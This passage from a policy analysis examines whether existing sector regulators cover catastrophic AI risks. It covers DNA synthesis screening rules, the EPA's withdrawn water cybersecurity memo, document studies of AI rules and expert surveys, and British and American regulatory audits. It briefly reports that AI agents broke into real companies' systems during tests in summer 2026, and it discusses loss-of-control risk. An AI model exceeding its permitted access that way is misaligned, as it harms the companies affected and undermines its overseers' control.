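Unlike the grass and mosquitoes, synthetic DNA might threaten mass casualties. It is also relevant to the worry about AI and pathogens, because someone who gets a virus design from a model still has to make the virus. Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence, and some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening an order means comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

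Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace concern about this risk to 2002, when scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic pieces. A few years later, some companies were already screening orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended common, mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from compliant suppliers.

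The government didn't adopt a funding rule until 2024. An interagency working group convened in 2007 had preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update than legislation and wouldn't require a new regulatory apparatus. The health department published that guidance in 2010. States didn't fill the gap either. A Maryland legislator proposed certifying suppliers in 2021, but the sponsors withdrew the bill after the state's technology industry group objected that the matter needed federal regulation.

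*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a 2015 review found widespread compliance with voluntary screening, and that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, although smaller ones did so inconsistently. This record is less reassuring than it would be for most safety problems, because a person planning an attack needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

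Some older laws did apply. Export controls and the rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, restrict certain genetic sequences whoever is paying. These rules, too, rely on lists that officials wrote mainly for organisms and toxins that already existed. In 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox was not on the select agent list. A broader rule would have been hard to write, though. A 2010 National Academies study found that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease.

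On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order. It divides the work among existing bodies, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describe:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards, tests screening tools and maintains the list of dangerous sequences.
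- The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of approved suppliers.
- Those suppliers verify their customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, through an approved screening tool.
- Federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports of flagged orders.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

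The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The *Guardian* reporter's fragment was long enough to need screening under the new policy, but the policy would not cover an American who ordered the same fragment without a federal grant. Many suppliers would probably screen the order anyway, but none would have to.

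Critics have found other weaknesses. In a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. NIST's duties also depend on available funding, and the precedent is poor. A 2023 order gave NIST and the homeland security department related tasks, but neither had produced the required materials when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

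Several groups want Congress to cover private buyers too. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, made recommendations on screening in its April 2025 final report. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening in the private sector. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and see strong momentum. But their list includes two letters and five bills, so it mostly measures attention. It shows that a risk without a regulator can get plenty of attention and still lack a binding rule for everyone.

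NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants to close the gap through existing agencies rather than a new one. The Commerce Department would write binding rules, and NIST, which is part of that department, would test the screening tools.

### Cyber checks in water inspections

The American government divides critical infrastructure into sectors, such as energy, water and finance, and names a federal agency to lead on the security of each. The lead agency usually knows the industry well but may have little power to give companies orders. Biotechnology has no sector of its own, so in September 2026 members of both parties proposed legislation directing CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help protect it (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*).

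The EPA is the lead agency for the water sector. Computers control the pumps, valves and chemical dosing at many waterworks, and an intruder could use them to interrupt the supply or make the water unsafe. The EPA was concerned that some water systems had not taken even basic security precautions. It had no specific cybersecurity rule for them, but state officials already inspected water systems every three years in what the regulations call a sanitary survey.

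In a memorandum of 3 March 2023, the EPA told the states that existing regulations required them to assess the cybersecurity of these control systems during the surveys or through an equivalent process. In effect, it tried to cover a new risk by reinterpreting an old inspection. This was quick because it required neither a new law nor a formal rule.

It was also easy for opponents to challenge. In April the attorneys general of Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court. They argued that it was really a new rule, issued without the required public notice, according to a summary on JD Supra. Two associations of water utilities joined the litigation. The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. The EPA withdrew it in October because of the lawsuit, Fox (2023) told state officials in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*.

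The utilities said they supported strong cybersecurity but opposed this way of getting it. In January, their associations had asked the EPA to drop the idea, arguing that it would be ineffective and burdensome, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). The American Water Works Association said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job" and repeated this after the withdrawal (AWWA, 2023). The objection is reasonable, even though utilities have an obvious interest in avoiding inspections, because an inspector who knows how to check a well or a filter may not know whether a hacker could reach the pump controls.

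After the withdrawal, the EPA could no longer make every state check water systems' cybersecurity, but it still described the issue as one of its highest priorities and promised to keep working with states. This case fits the dilution theory badly because the agency pushing for action had many other tasks.

### Three causes of a gap

A risk may go unregulated because regulators lack the legal power, the expertise or the will to act. A new agency would help with some of these problems much more than others.

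Private buyers of DNA are the clearest case of a gap in legal authority. The White House can attach conditions to federal grants, but only Congress can impose a general duty on private laboratories. Without such a law, a new biosecurity agency could no more enforce that duty than NIST can. If Congress passes one, it can give the powers to the Commerce Department just as easily as to a new agency. The best argument for a new agency is that legislators who create one have to think about what it should cover, whereas an existing agency applying an old statute to a new risk has to start from plant pests or sanitary surveys. But a new statute also needs a test for when it applies, and a threshold of training compute could miss a dangerous AI model much as the plant pest rules missed the bluegrass.

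A new agency is more useful when regulators have power but lack expertise. If the EPA had won in court, every state would have needed people who could assess control systems, and there may not have been enough of them. One national team could have hired specialists and sent them to the waterworks where an attack would do the most harm. But a shared technical body can provide much of the same benefit. Under the DNA policy, NIST tests the screening tools so that the health department and thousands of laboratories don't have to.

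Lack of will is the hardest cause to diagnose. The agriculture department's unfinished rules might reflect unwillingness, a staff shortage, or disagreement about what the rules should say. Its decision on the bluegrass as a weed isn't good evidence of unwillingness, because officials assessed the risk and gave reasons for thinking it small. A better test is whether an agency with clear powers and competent staff ever examines the risk.

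If an agency doesn't examine a risk because other work comes first, a separate body with its own budget would probably help. It would help much less if the reluctance came from higher up. In 2007 officials from across the government chose voluntary DNA screening, and a specialised agency answering to the same White House might have had to accept that choice. The states and utilities whose opposition defeated the EPA could also have sued a new agency, which would have needed a clearer statute to win.

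## Document studies of which AI risks current rules cover

The biotechnology and cybersecurity cases are few and come from one country, and writers recorded most of them because somebody had found a gap. Two studies published in 2026 avoid some of that bias by counting what large collections of AI rules cover. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, and Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 American federal documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. If spreading AI risk across existing regulators weakens attention to catastrophic harm, such harm should rarely appear in these rules, or appear only in rules that nobody can enforce.

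### How the twenty-jurisdiction study worked

Schwab and colleagues chose places that have to govern models built elsewhere, which they defined as places where no locally based developer had trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. This criterion excluded the United States and China but not France or Canada, because published estimates put Mistral AI and Cohere, their respective developers, below the threshold. The researchers also selected for a spread of regions and for languages they could read, so the sample isn't random, and they warn against generalising from it.

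Five researchers searched official sources for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test AI or check claims about it, prohibitions and the monitoring that goes with them, and duties to report serious incidents. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to a risk specific to general-purpose AI. The researchers found 101 qualifying documents.

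Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were special cases, because a provision on either qualified a document even if the rest of it dealt with AI in general. This slightly favoured catastrophic risks, so the low counts are harder to dismiss as a side effect of the method. But the researchers left out defence and national security, where governments often keep their rules secret, so there may be provisions on weapons that outsiders cannot count.

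Most inventories of AI law list only existing rules, so a blank may mean that no rule exists or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after completing a set search, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions and confirmed 205 absences. South Africa had no provisions after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026.

These are counts of text, generally with one record for each section of a document, so a long list of recommendations can produce more records than a short, powerful statute. A language model helped extract about four fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

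### What sectoral rules can reach

Twenty-five of the 101 documents govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Finance has the most, with 21 provisions, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. The remaining sectors are elections, the courts, children's safety, health, cybersecurity and market competition. Energy isn't on the list, although Ofgem has written AI guidance for British power companies. This is probably because the study left out guidance on AI in general, so a sector's absence doesn't necessarily mean its regulator has done nothing about AI.

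The financial rules show what the sectoral approach does well. All five documents are guidance or something similar, and none creates a statutory duty. Yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the documents' 21 provisions as enforceable, because the bodies that issued them have powers over the firms. A bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence if it ignores its central bank's AI guidance. Regulators can also issue guidance quickly, since no legislature has to vote on it. Hung and colleagues found American federal AI measures that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days.

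Financial supervisors also look beyond unfair lending. One of the five documents is a May 2026 statement by the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. If a simple version of the dilution argument were right, we would not expect bodies with so much other work to take up a security risk from the most advanced models. The statement is only an output, though, and doesn't show how many FCA staff work on the subject.

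Sectoral rules are much worse at reaching the people who build models. Of the 97 provisions, 25 apply to providers, the companies that supply AI. Only four of those call for examining the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Three are from Singapore and one is from Britain's competition authority. Every enforceable sectoral provision concerns a system already running inside an organisation that the regulator supervises.

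Schwab and colleagues conclude that regulating AI by sector brings "enforceability and speed at the cost of reach". This trade-off is bad for preventing catastrophic harm, because the dangerous capabilities are in the model. It is much better for preventing fraud or bad lending decisions, which a bank can often do by itself.

Rules written specifically for AI seldom apply to developers either. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing and verification across all 101 documents, but only six are in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU's dedicated AI law and one in South Korea's, require the company that built a model to test it. No sectoral rule in the sample requires this, and neither do most of the horizontal documents. A critic who compares British guidance with the EU's act is therefore comparing a typical sectoral regime with an unusual dedicated one.

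The rules' limited reach may also be partly due to where AI developers are based. No government in the sample can license or tax an American developer as it would a domestic one, whichever body it puts in charge. The EU's duties do apply to foreign developers that sell there, but a small country has less bargaining power. The study can't separate the effect of using sector regulators from the effect of having no frontier developer at home.

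Governments have a reason to keep using older bodies, which are more likely to have enforcement powers. Only about 13% of the bodies created for AI have such powers, compared with roughly 58% of the older ones, going by the study's overall figure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on its findings. Elsewhere, the people who could recognise a dangerous model mostly work in different institutions from the people who could order a company to act.

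### Old triggers and the missing combined picture

Serious-incident reporting is the area where the researchers most often found no provision. They counted 27 provisions and 78 confirmed absences, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. They think a workable duty has to specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to someone who doesn't file it. Only three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

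Eight of the 27 provisions send reports through channels that governments originally set up for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, and harmful online content. This saves time because firms already know whom to tell, but the channels usually keep the old triggers described earlier.

Better drafting can fix this without a new agency. Israel did so with its money-laundering channel. India requires certain cyber incidents to be reported to its computer emergency team within six hours, and it has added AI-assisted exploitation to the list. Under South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines, firms should report even when they only fear a serious AI incident may occur. But Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

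Older regimes can require more than the new AI rules do. Some financial regulations require firms to check whether their incidents share a cause, but no AI document in the sample requires this.

No body combines the reports, and this gap is harder to fix because each reporting duty requires one organisation to report on the things it controls. One provision requires a supervisor to get an overall view of the models its licensees use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

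This weakens Landau's argument for overlap, which works only if regulators pass on what they notice. The lack of an overall picture is not solely the fault of the sectoral approach, though. Even the EU's reporting rules, the most complete in the sample, let authorities see only one provider at a time. An earlier comparison of the EU's rules with California's, cited by Schwab and colleagues, also found no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. A government could give this job to an existing body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, as easily as to a new one, but none in the sample has yet done either.

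### Weapons and loss of control in the twenty jurisdictions

Among the provisions that require assessment of large-scale risks, 11 cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 11 cover loss of control, compared with 21 for fundamental rights and 21 for cyber risks. A provision can count in several categories, and 29 apply to risks in general, which might include catastrophic ones without naming them.

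Where these provisions appear matters more than how many there are. Six of the 11 on weapons apply before a model's release, five in EU documents and one in a voluntary Singaporean testing framework. Three others assign the risk assessment to a public authority. For loss of control, all five provisions that apply before release are the EU's, and four others assign the assessment to authorities. None of the provisions that assign assessment to an authority applies specifically before release, so in most of these places the state plans to monitor models already on the market.

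Only two documents in the sample call for tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. They are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a description by Britain's AI Security Institute of its own methods. Uplift tests are perhaps the most relevant ones for pathogen risks, because a model that can correct a novice's mistakes is much more dangerous than one that repeats a textbook.

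The researchers also counted 127 prohibitions. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the capability to carry out cyberattacks. More of them concern loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those are in documents from the Emirates, mostly ones on ethics. Other governments approach this risk differently. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches, and India wants a human to approve an AI system's critical actions.

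The single prohibition on weapons understates what the law already covers, because a study of AI rules would not include general criminal law. Making a nerve agent is a serious crime in most countries whether or not a chatbot helps. The prohibitions cluster in subjects such as child safety and manipulation, where legislators could extend an existing offence to cover AI. But criminal law on weapons usually doesn't require developers to find out beforehand whether their models would help someone make one.

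Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify who would detect a breach. That includes 27 of the 39 outright bans.

A dedicated AI law doesn't necessarily cover catastrophic risks. South Korea's law names no catastrophic category. Britain, which relies on existing regulators, names more kinds of risk than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in recommendations and descriptions of the government's own monitoring.

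### Counting risks in 684 American documents

Hung and colleagues studied federal laws, bills, orders and agency papers from AGORA, a public database, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document had a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks and 14 sectors. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the subject, 2 means it has a brief mention, and 3 means it sets out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

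The table gives two measures based on the scores for some of the risks. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth is the share of those mentions that score 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in depth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
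| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 | 11% |

More documents cover the use of AI for mass harm than cover discrimination, and they are just as likely to discuss mass harm in detail as discrimination. If everyday harms were drawing attention away from catastrophic ones, we would expect more documents to cover discrimination. Only 7% of the documents cover mass-harm misuse in detail, but the share is no higher for most other risks.

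Fewer documents cover loss of control. Only 38 mention AI that pursues its own goals, about a third as many as mention mass-harm misuse, and only ten cover it in depth, about a fifth as many as cover mass-harm misuse in depth. Only one of the 684 documents covers risks from interacting agents in depth, which may include collusion between agents or failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

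Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit an established category of regulation, such as privacy or computer security, and less about risks for which nobody is clearly responsible. That would explain the difference, since governments had agencies for weapons and cyberattacks long before they worried about AI. Loss of control could also get less attention because it is a newer concern. The collection ends in January 2026, before that summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. If novelty is the reason, documents written since then should contain much more about loss of control. The increase should be smaller, or come mainly from bills that would create a new responsibility, if the reason is that no agency considers loss of control part of its job.

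The counts are approximate. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the documents after researchers compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-proliferation, so it probably covers some discussion of loss of control. An appendix also swaps the descriptions of fraud and mass-harm misuse. If the error is in the labels rather than the descriptions, the figures for mass-harm misuse would be 160 and 62, and the contrast with loss of control would be even larger.

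### What the experts in the Delphi survey thought

A count of documents can't show whether a risk deserves more attention, so Hung and colleagues used a Delphi survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, as a standard of comparison. In a Delphi survey, a group of experts answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

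The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 84 were eligible to rate cyberattacks and weapons, 125 to rate AI pursuing its own goals, and 109 to rate interacting agents.

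For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or the environment. On average, the experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further measures, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. For AI pursuing its own goals, the figures were about 17% and 9%.

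I would be a mistake to read these as forecasts.

 

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and few have a record of accurate predictions. The survey can also count a purely financial loss as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

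The ratings are more useful for comparing risks, since a general tendency to worry should raise all of them. The experts thought AI pursuing its own goals was about four fifths as likely to be catastrophic as cyberattacks and weapons, but only a fifth as many federal documents covered it in detail. The groups of experts who rated the two risks were partly different, but this probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because the gap in coverage is much larger than the gap in ratings.

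The experts also rated how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 to 5. Finance had a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. To compare ratings with documents, Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mentioned the sector. Finance, for example, scores 1 for vulnerability to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the mismatch is 0.8. The researchers then combined the 24 mismatches for each sector, giving extra weight to large ones, and calculated a second version that also accounts for depth.

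Finance has the widest mismatch on the first version, and finance and health have the widest on the second. National security appears in 415 documents and gets detailed treatment in 282 of them, compared with 93 and 36 for finance and 170 and 67 for health. These results also fit poorly with the view that ordinary harms crowd out security, because the sectors where ordinary harms occur have received less attention relative to their vulnerability.

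This doesn't mean that Washington covers catastrophic risk well. Even if all 112 documents on mass-harm misuse also mentioned national security, nearly three quarters of the 415 national security documents would be about something else. The ranking is also somewhat fragile, since health and national security swapped places when Hung and colleagues changed one assumption about how much a brief mention should count.

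Finance and health may not be neglected either. Both sectors have a great deal of general regulation, which AGORA leaves out unless it deals directly with AI. If a bank supervisor can already punish a bank for relying on a faulty model, it may not need a new document specifically about AI. A wide mismatch could therefore mean that the sectoral approach is working. The measure is also demanding, because a sector with the highest vulnerability to a risk scores zero only if every document on that risk mentions the sector.

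The survey supports one of the critics' points more directly. For nearly every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most sector regulators have no authority over these developers. Saeri and colleagues recognise that sharing responsibility more widely could provide several layers of defence, but warn that it could also create an "accountability sink", where nobody takes responsibility because everyone shares it.

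### Why the sectoral approach is hard to isolate

Both studies are based on policy documents, so they could overstate what regulators do, just as counting climate adaptation plans would overstate how much adaptation has happened. They could also understate it, because a regulator can phone a bank about a dangerous system without publishing anything.

The American figures are a weaker guide to what regulators do than the international ones, because they include bills that never passed. A senator's failed proposal on bioweapons raises the count for mass-harm misuse but doesn't show how an existing regulator spends its time. The figures also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

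Neither study compares similar governments that differ only in whether they use existing regulators. Britain and the EU differ in their approach to AI, but also in market size and legal tradition. The American collection mixes instructions to existing agencies with proposals for new ones.

Researchers could divide the same 684 documents into those that give work to an existing agency and those that would create a new body, then compare how often each group covers weapons or loss of control in depth. They could make the same comparison for the twenty jurisdictions, between the 97 sectoral provisions and the other 285. A large difference would suggest that existing regulators' fields narrow the range of risks officials write about. It would not establish dilution, because dilution also concerns effort, which the wording of documents doesn't measure.

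## Audits and inquiries into existing regulators that took on AI

Auditors and parliamentary committees can question officials about how hard they worked to carry out the documents they were responsible for, which a count of documents can't show. Britain has the most material because its regulators have dealt with AI under one national policy since 2023. In the United States, federal auditors have checked how agencies assessed AI risks to infrastructure such as power and water. American bank regulators have also had to decide whether their guidance covers the newest kinds of AI.

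### Britain's regulators and the AI Security Institute

The 2023 white paper asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields. Less than a year later, in February 2024, the government offered them £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish plans by the end of April. It also acknowledged that this approach might leave some risks uncovered, because the regulators' powers might not deal effectively with highly capable general-purpose models. It said the developers of such models would probably need binding rules eventually.

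The £10 million was a modest sum that, split evenly among ten regulators, would give each £1 million. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, each regulator could employ ten for one year or two for five years. The government had already committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

Britain is an imperfect test of dilution because the government gave the gravest risks to a specialist institute, so the regulators had some reason to leave them alone. If Ofgem does nothing about pathogens, that could be a sensible division of labour rather than neglect. But the division is incomplete, because neither the institute nor Ofgem can make a developer fix a dangerous model.

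The regulators' work on AI has mostly followed their existing interests. The law firm Bird & Bird reviewed their work up to early 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office was working on biometrics, automated decisions and the personal data that AI agents handle. Ofgem's guidance covered governance, transparency and sustainability, and it was watching for pricing algorithms that collude. The medicines regulator was testing how its device rules apply to real AI products through its AI Airlock scheme. The review describes no work on weapons or loss of control by these three regulators or by the competition, financial conduct and communications regulators. A law firm writing for companies might leave out confidential security work, but published plans to deal with catastrophic harm would probably have interested its clients.

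Some of the regulators seem to lack the people to do much more. Bird & Bird considers that several have too little money and technical expertise to deal with AI meaningfully. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has a data and technology unit of 80 people, is better off and has been one of the most active. It opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. In four of them, it concluded that it had no jurisdiction to investigate in depth.

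The CMA's difficulty in these cases was legal, so an amendment to its own statute might have helped, but more staff would not have. It spent 15 months on Microsoft and OpenAI before deciding that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The Amazon deal did not meet the tests for CMA review based on the target's turnover and market share. Parliament has since added another test, which might have covered that deal if it had been in force.

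Four of the regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the FCA and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their plan for 2025–26 was to work out how their rules apply to AI and to resolve any conflicts between those rules. In October 2025 they asked businesses what made AI agents hard to deploy under the rules. This coordination helps if two regulators give a company contradictory instructions. It does less for a risk that none of the four regulates, and the energy and medicines regulators aren't members. Some members of Parliament have proposed a statutory AI Authority, partly to coordinate regulators more widely.

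Labour's shift from enforcement towards promoting innovation may also affect how strict regulators are. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has told firms that it will "not come after you every time something goes wrong". Neither the FCA nor Ofgem had taken any enforcement action over AI by early 2026. That doesn't prove they were lenient, since they may have had few serious cases. But the government has deliberately given regulators a duty to promote the technology, the kind of competing goal that critics blamed for failures at the American offshore drilling regulator.

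Regulators that looked closely at AI tended to find ordinary harms. The Information Commissioner's Office ran voluntary audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics, and some had collected millions of profiles from job sites and social media without the users' knowledge. The office made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. The multitask model predicts that regulators will favour work like this because they can report the results to Parliament. But the audits were worth doing, and nothing suggests that the auditors would otherwise have worked on catastrophic risks such as pathogens.

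### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly with social media in mind. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. This includes some chatbots, but not those that only talk to a single user, don't search the web and can't produce pornography, whatever advice they give. Ofcom published guidance on which chatbots the Act covers.

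Ofcom did use the Act where it applied. In November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images from photographs, for failing to check users' ages. It then opened a formal investigation into the use of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Ofcom can act on an image that Grok makes and a user posts on X, because users share content there, but it might not be able to act on the same image from a standalone chatbot.

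In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, after public anger over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. This amendment gave an existing regulator more work, much as the new merger test did for the CMA.

The government responded to this gap much faster than to the one it had conceded in February 2024. Within weeks of the scandal, ministers promised to deal with chatbots, but in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of any statutory power to access models as a gap. Ministers and Parliament were responsible for both decisions, not Ofcom. The chatbot case had identifiable victims, while the other gap concerned a possible future disaster. A new AI agency would depend on the same ministers for its powers.

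### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded, after an inquiry begun almost a year earlier, that the FCA and the Bank of England were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. It accused them of a "wait and see" approach. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the two regulators to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. It also asked the FCA for guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand the AI they oversee.

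In replies published in April, the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank all rejected criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (FIN, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). They argued that their existing frameworks already apply to AI.

The Bank's case is the most detailed. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, writes as the deputy governor responsible for financial stability. She pointed out that the Bank had issued principles in 2023 on how banks should manage the risks of their models, with AI specifically in mind. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole system, had named four concerns about AI in April 2025:

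- banks and insurers relying on AI for their core financial decisions
- traders relying on AI in financial markets
- failures at the companies that supply AI services
- attackers using AI

An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two severe cyberattack scenarios involving AI, for firms to use in their own tests.

The Bank had clearly worked on the subject, but most of what Breeden listed was papers, surveys, roundtables and discussion groups, which an evaluator of mainstreaming would class as outputs. She wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing AI risks but gave no figure for staff or spending. The letter therefore doesn't show whether AI work displaced other work, or whether much of the time went to the most severe risks.

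The Bank agreed with the aim of the proposed stress tests but not quite with the method. It is studying a range of economic outcomes from AI to inform its existing stress tests, and is adding AI scenarios to existing exercises on cyberattacks and operational failures. It is also simulating AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when they might all sell at once and worsen a crash.

This is mainstreaming on a small scale, and there is a good argument for it. The people who run the Bank's existing exercises already know how banks fail, and a cyberattack does much the same damage whether or not an AI helped to plan it. But an AI scenario has to compete with wars, property crashes and interest rate shocks for a place in each exercise. The committee could find out whether AI was crowded out by asking, in a year or two, how many exercises had included a severe AI scenario and what any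 bank had changed as a result.

The committee's third main request was for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Britain has had rules since the end of 2024 for such companies, whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a company, the financial regulators can oversee the services it provides to banks. The committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow. Breeden confirmed in April that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and said officials were still gathering evidence.

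This is better evidence of slowness than anything in the regulators' plans, because nobody needed to pass a law first. It could have an innocent explanation, since a designation imposes costs on a company and officials may want to be able to defend it in court. The regime is also one of the few ways a British sector regulator can reach an AI developer. But it is triggered by a failure or disruption of the developer's service, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen while the service ran normally.

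### The joint statement of May 2026

About six weeks after Breeden's letter, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued their joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current frontier models could already do more in cyberattacks than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and expected the danger to grow with the next models. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix software weaknesses faster, check their suppliers' software, and be able to recover quickly. They also told firms with old, unsupported systems to account for the added exposure when deciding what to spend.

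The statement is good evidence that a sector regulator can take up a severe risk quickly. In April the Financial Policy Committee had found that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. By May the authorities were warning about attackers using frontier models, which are a danger even to banks that use no AI. A large enough attack could pass the $1 billion threshold in California's law, so the warning is partly about catastrophic harm.

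Parliamentary pressure may have helped, as the multitask model predicts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the industry group's AI taskforce dates from 2024, before the inquiry began. The simplest explanation is that protecting banks from hackers was already part of the authorities' job. They had rules on operational resilience and an industry group to work with, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was publishing technical advice.

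The authorities moved quickly partly because they asked for little that was new. According to a note at the end, the statement brings together existing messages and introduces no new expectations. A bank that ignored it might still breach the resilience rules it is based on. But the authorities addressed it to firms that might be attacked. They did not ask developers to make their models less useful to attackers, and they have little power to require it.

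Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that by October the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors were worried that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had feared. The report followed a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies' systems. It relies on anonymous sources, who described what supervisors asked for but not what banks did. Even so, it suggests that judging regulators by their publications can miss private supervision of this kind, which leaves little trace in a database of AI rules.

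### Seventeen American risk assessments

The clearest audit of sector agencies working on AI comes from the United States. In October 2023 President Biden gave the agencies that lead on critical infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI might endanger their sectors, and ordered them to repeat the assessment every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compared all 17 with six steps it drew from federal guidance on assessing risk, and published the results in December 2024.

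| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
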